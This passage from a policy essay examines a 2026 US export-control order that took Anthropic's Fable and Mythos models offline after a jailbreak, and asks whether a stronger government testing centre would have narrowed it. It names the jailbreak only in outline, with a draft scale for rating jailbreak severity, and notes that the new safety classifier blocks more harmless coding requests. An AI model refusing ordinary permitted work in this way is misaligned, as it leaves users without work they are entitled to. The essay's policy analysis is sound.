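Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one section of the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One of the regulations lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used them mainly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

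The order was new in treating an AI model as a controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the order also covered foreigners from every country, whereas the military intelligence rule covers only a defined set of countries.

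Lawyers differed over whether the order was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use counts as an export. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond what the statute allows.

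### How access returned, and the delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. More than a hundred American companies and federal agencies could then use the model, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after nineteen days offline.

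In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, which stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company promised to expand the government's early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. In his letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick says that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on releases of future models. The block ended, but it left a closer and partly private arrangement between the company and the government, as Higgs's account of crises would predict.

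OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. After OpenAI showed the government what the model could do, the White House asked it to limit the release to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government picking customers. The government later approved a wider release.

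The government treated GPT-5.6 more mildly than Fable, since nobody lost access to a model they were already using. A supporter of capacity building could credit the early contact between OpenAI and the government. But OpenAI had just watched officials shut down a competitor's main product, so it had good reason to agree to whatever they asked. Altman was also on better terms with the White House than Anthropic's leaders were, and had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit the week before.

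### What a stronger testing centre might have changed

CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before the block, and UK AISI had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, so the case doesn't show what happens when nobody in government has examined a model. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders, in which CAISI had a peripheral role.

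With more staff and standing, CAISI could have checked quickly whether Amazon's technique gave hackers anything new. On 12 June officials had Amazon's report and Anthropic's assurance that other models could do the same. A team with access to several companies' models might have repeated the test on all of them within a day or two. If its results had matched those Anthropic later published, officials could have asked for a better classifier and left Fable online. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard.

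The centre could also have had a severity scale ready. After the block, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first. An agreed scale could also support a narrower legal order. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer, instead of sending one developer a private letter.

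However, better evidence would not have removed the administration's distrust of Anthropic. The NSA, which has some of the government's best hackers, reportedly wanted the controls, so a stronger CAISI would probably have done more to narrow or shorten the block than to prevent it. The way the block ended gives this some support, because CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. But Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, so the tests may not have been decisive.

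### Lettuce warnings and bomb-making instructions

Food safety offers a cleaner example of information narrowing a restriction. In November 2018 American health officials linked an outbreak of *E. coli* to romaine lettuce but could not tell which farms it came from. They told people not to eat any romaine and asked the industry to withdraw it from sale. Six days later they narrowed the warning to romaine from parts of California, and growers agreed to start labelling romaine with its harvest region. During another outbreak a year later, officials could limit their warning to romaine that came from the Salinas area or had no label, even though that outbreak eventually made more than twice as many people ill.

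The same agencies were dealing with the same food, so the labels are a likely reason for the narrower warning. But a label simply records where a lettuce grew, and no comparable fact would let an official determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Existing expertise also helped to narrow an American law on bomb-making instructions. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, would have criminalized distributing any such information online. Congress asked the Justice Department to study the question. In 1997 the department's lawyers reported that the information was already widely available, and that a law should punish only people who distributed it intending or knowing that someone would use it for a crime. Congress passed a law along those lines in 1999. The four-year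 delay may have helped as much as the expertise, because the alarm had time to fade.

Expertise did not narrow the restrictions on encryption. The NSA employed many of the country's best codebreakers in the 1990s, yet the government kept broad export controls that courts and the executive later undid. Part of the NSA's job was to read foreign messages, which strong encryption would make harder, so it had a reason to favour broad controls. Experts are more likely to narrow a restriction if the agency that employs them doesn't benefit from a broad one. That is a reason to keep a civilian testing centre separate from the intelligence agencies, whatever its budget.

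### The case for limiting old powers instead

Sceptics answer that a testing centre would give officials findings to justify a block. Lutnick's letter was easy to criticise partly because it explained so little. A CAISI report on Fable's hacking abilities could have made the same order easier to defend in court and in Congress. That is an advantage if the danger is real, but if it isn't, officials who already want a restriction could still pick the most alarming reading of an ambiguous test.

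A crude block may also end sooner because it angers so many people. Cutting off every user for nineteen days removes less access in total than a narrower rule that cuts off a tenth of users for a year, which averages 36.5 days across all users. Supporters therefore cannot assume that a well-designed restriction does less harm, because it might last much longer.

Many sceptics think the real problem is broad old statutes, which let the executive act against an AI company whether or not the government has any testers.

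| Existing power | What it allows | How officials have used it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring a licence for exports, with immediate effect | Chip sales to China; Fable and Mythos |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Keeping a company's products out of military work | Anthropic in March 2026, the first American business to receive it |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Demanding information; putting government orders first | Biden's reporting duty |
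| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Restricting dealings with foreigners after the president declares an emergency | A 2024 proposal to make cloud companies check foreign customers' identities |

On this view, Congress should limit these powers before it builds anything new. It could require published reasons, a short expiry date and prompt court review for any order that takes an AI service offline. Court review would be a large change, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for court review of agencies. Rozenshtein and the Atlantic Council both want Congress to set a clear legal process for restricting models, though neither argues against a testing centre. The Remote Access Security Act would instead confirm one of the powers Lutnick claimed.

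The sceptics are right that this would address the Fable order more directly than a larger CAISI would. But the statutes are hard to narrow, because the government also uses them for purposes that many critics of AI regulation support, such as keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military. Limiting existing powers also wouldn't stop a frightened Congress from creating new ones. House members proposed a "kill switch" for AI models within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. And officials didn't need a statute to delay GPT-5.6, though OpenAI might have refused the delay if officials had not just used one against Anthropic.

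Congress could both limit the old powers and pay for better testing. But if it limited those powers well, a testing centre would have fewer crude blocks to prevent, which would weaken this argument for capacity building.

### Comparisons that could settle more

Comparing countries that faced the same shock would help show whether capacity would have softened the Fable order, because we can't observe what the United States would have done in June 2026 with a stronger CAISI. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. Other EU countries had the same privacy law but did not block ChatGPT. A researcher could check whether their data protection authorities had more technical staff than Italy's.

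One case goes against the supporters' prediction. South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, and three months later its privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app for about ten weeks. The regulator was worried about personal data, which the institute was not set up to test. In both Italy and South Korea, regulators acted under general privacy laws, as the sceptics would expect.

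Such comparisons can mislead. A country may set up a testing body because its politicians already worry about AI, in which case it would restrict more models even if the testers had no influence. Countries also differ in what they can restrict, since only a government with authority over Anthropic could have made it withdraw a model worldwide.

Researchers could reduce these problems by starting from a list of shocks, such as serious jailbreaks, accidents and sudden jumps in capability, and recording what each government did next. For each restriction, they would note how many people it affected, how long it lasted, and whether later evidence supported it. Comparing one agency before and after it gained better information, as with the lettuce warnings, would avoid some of the differences between countries. The list would also have to include cases where testers reassured officials and the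 model stayed online, because the public may never hear about them.
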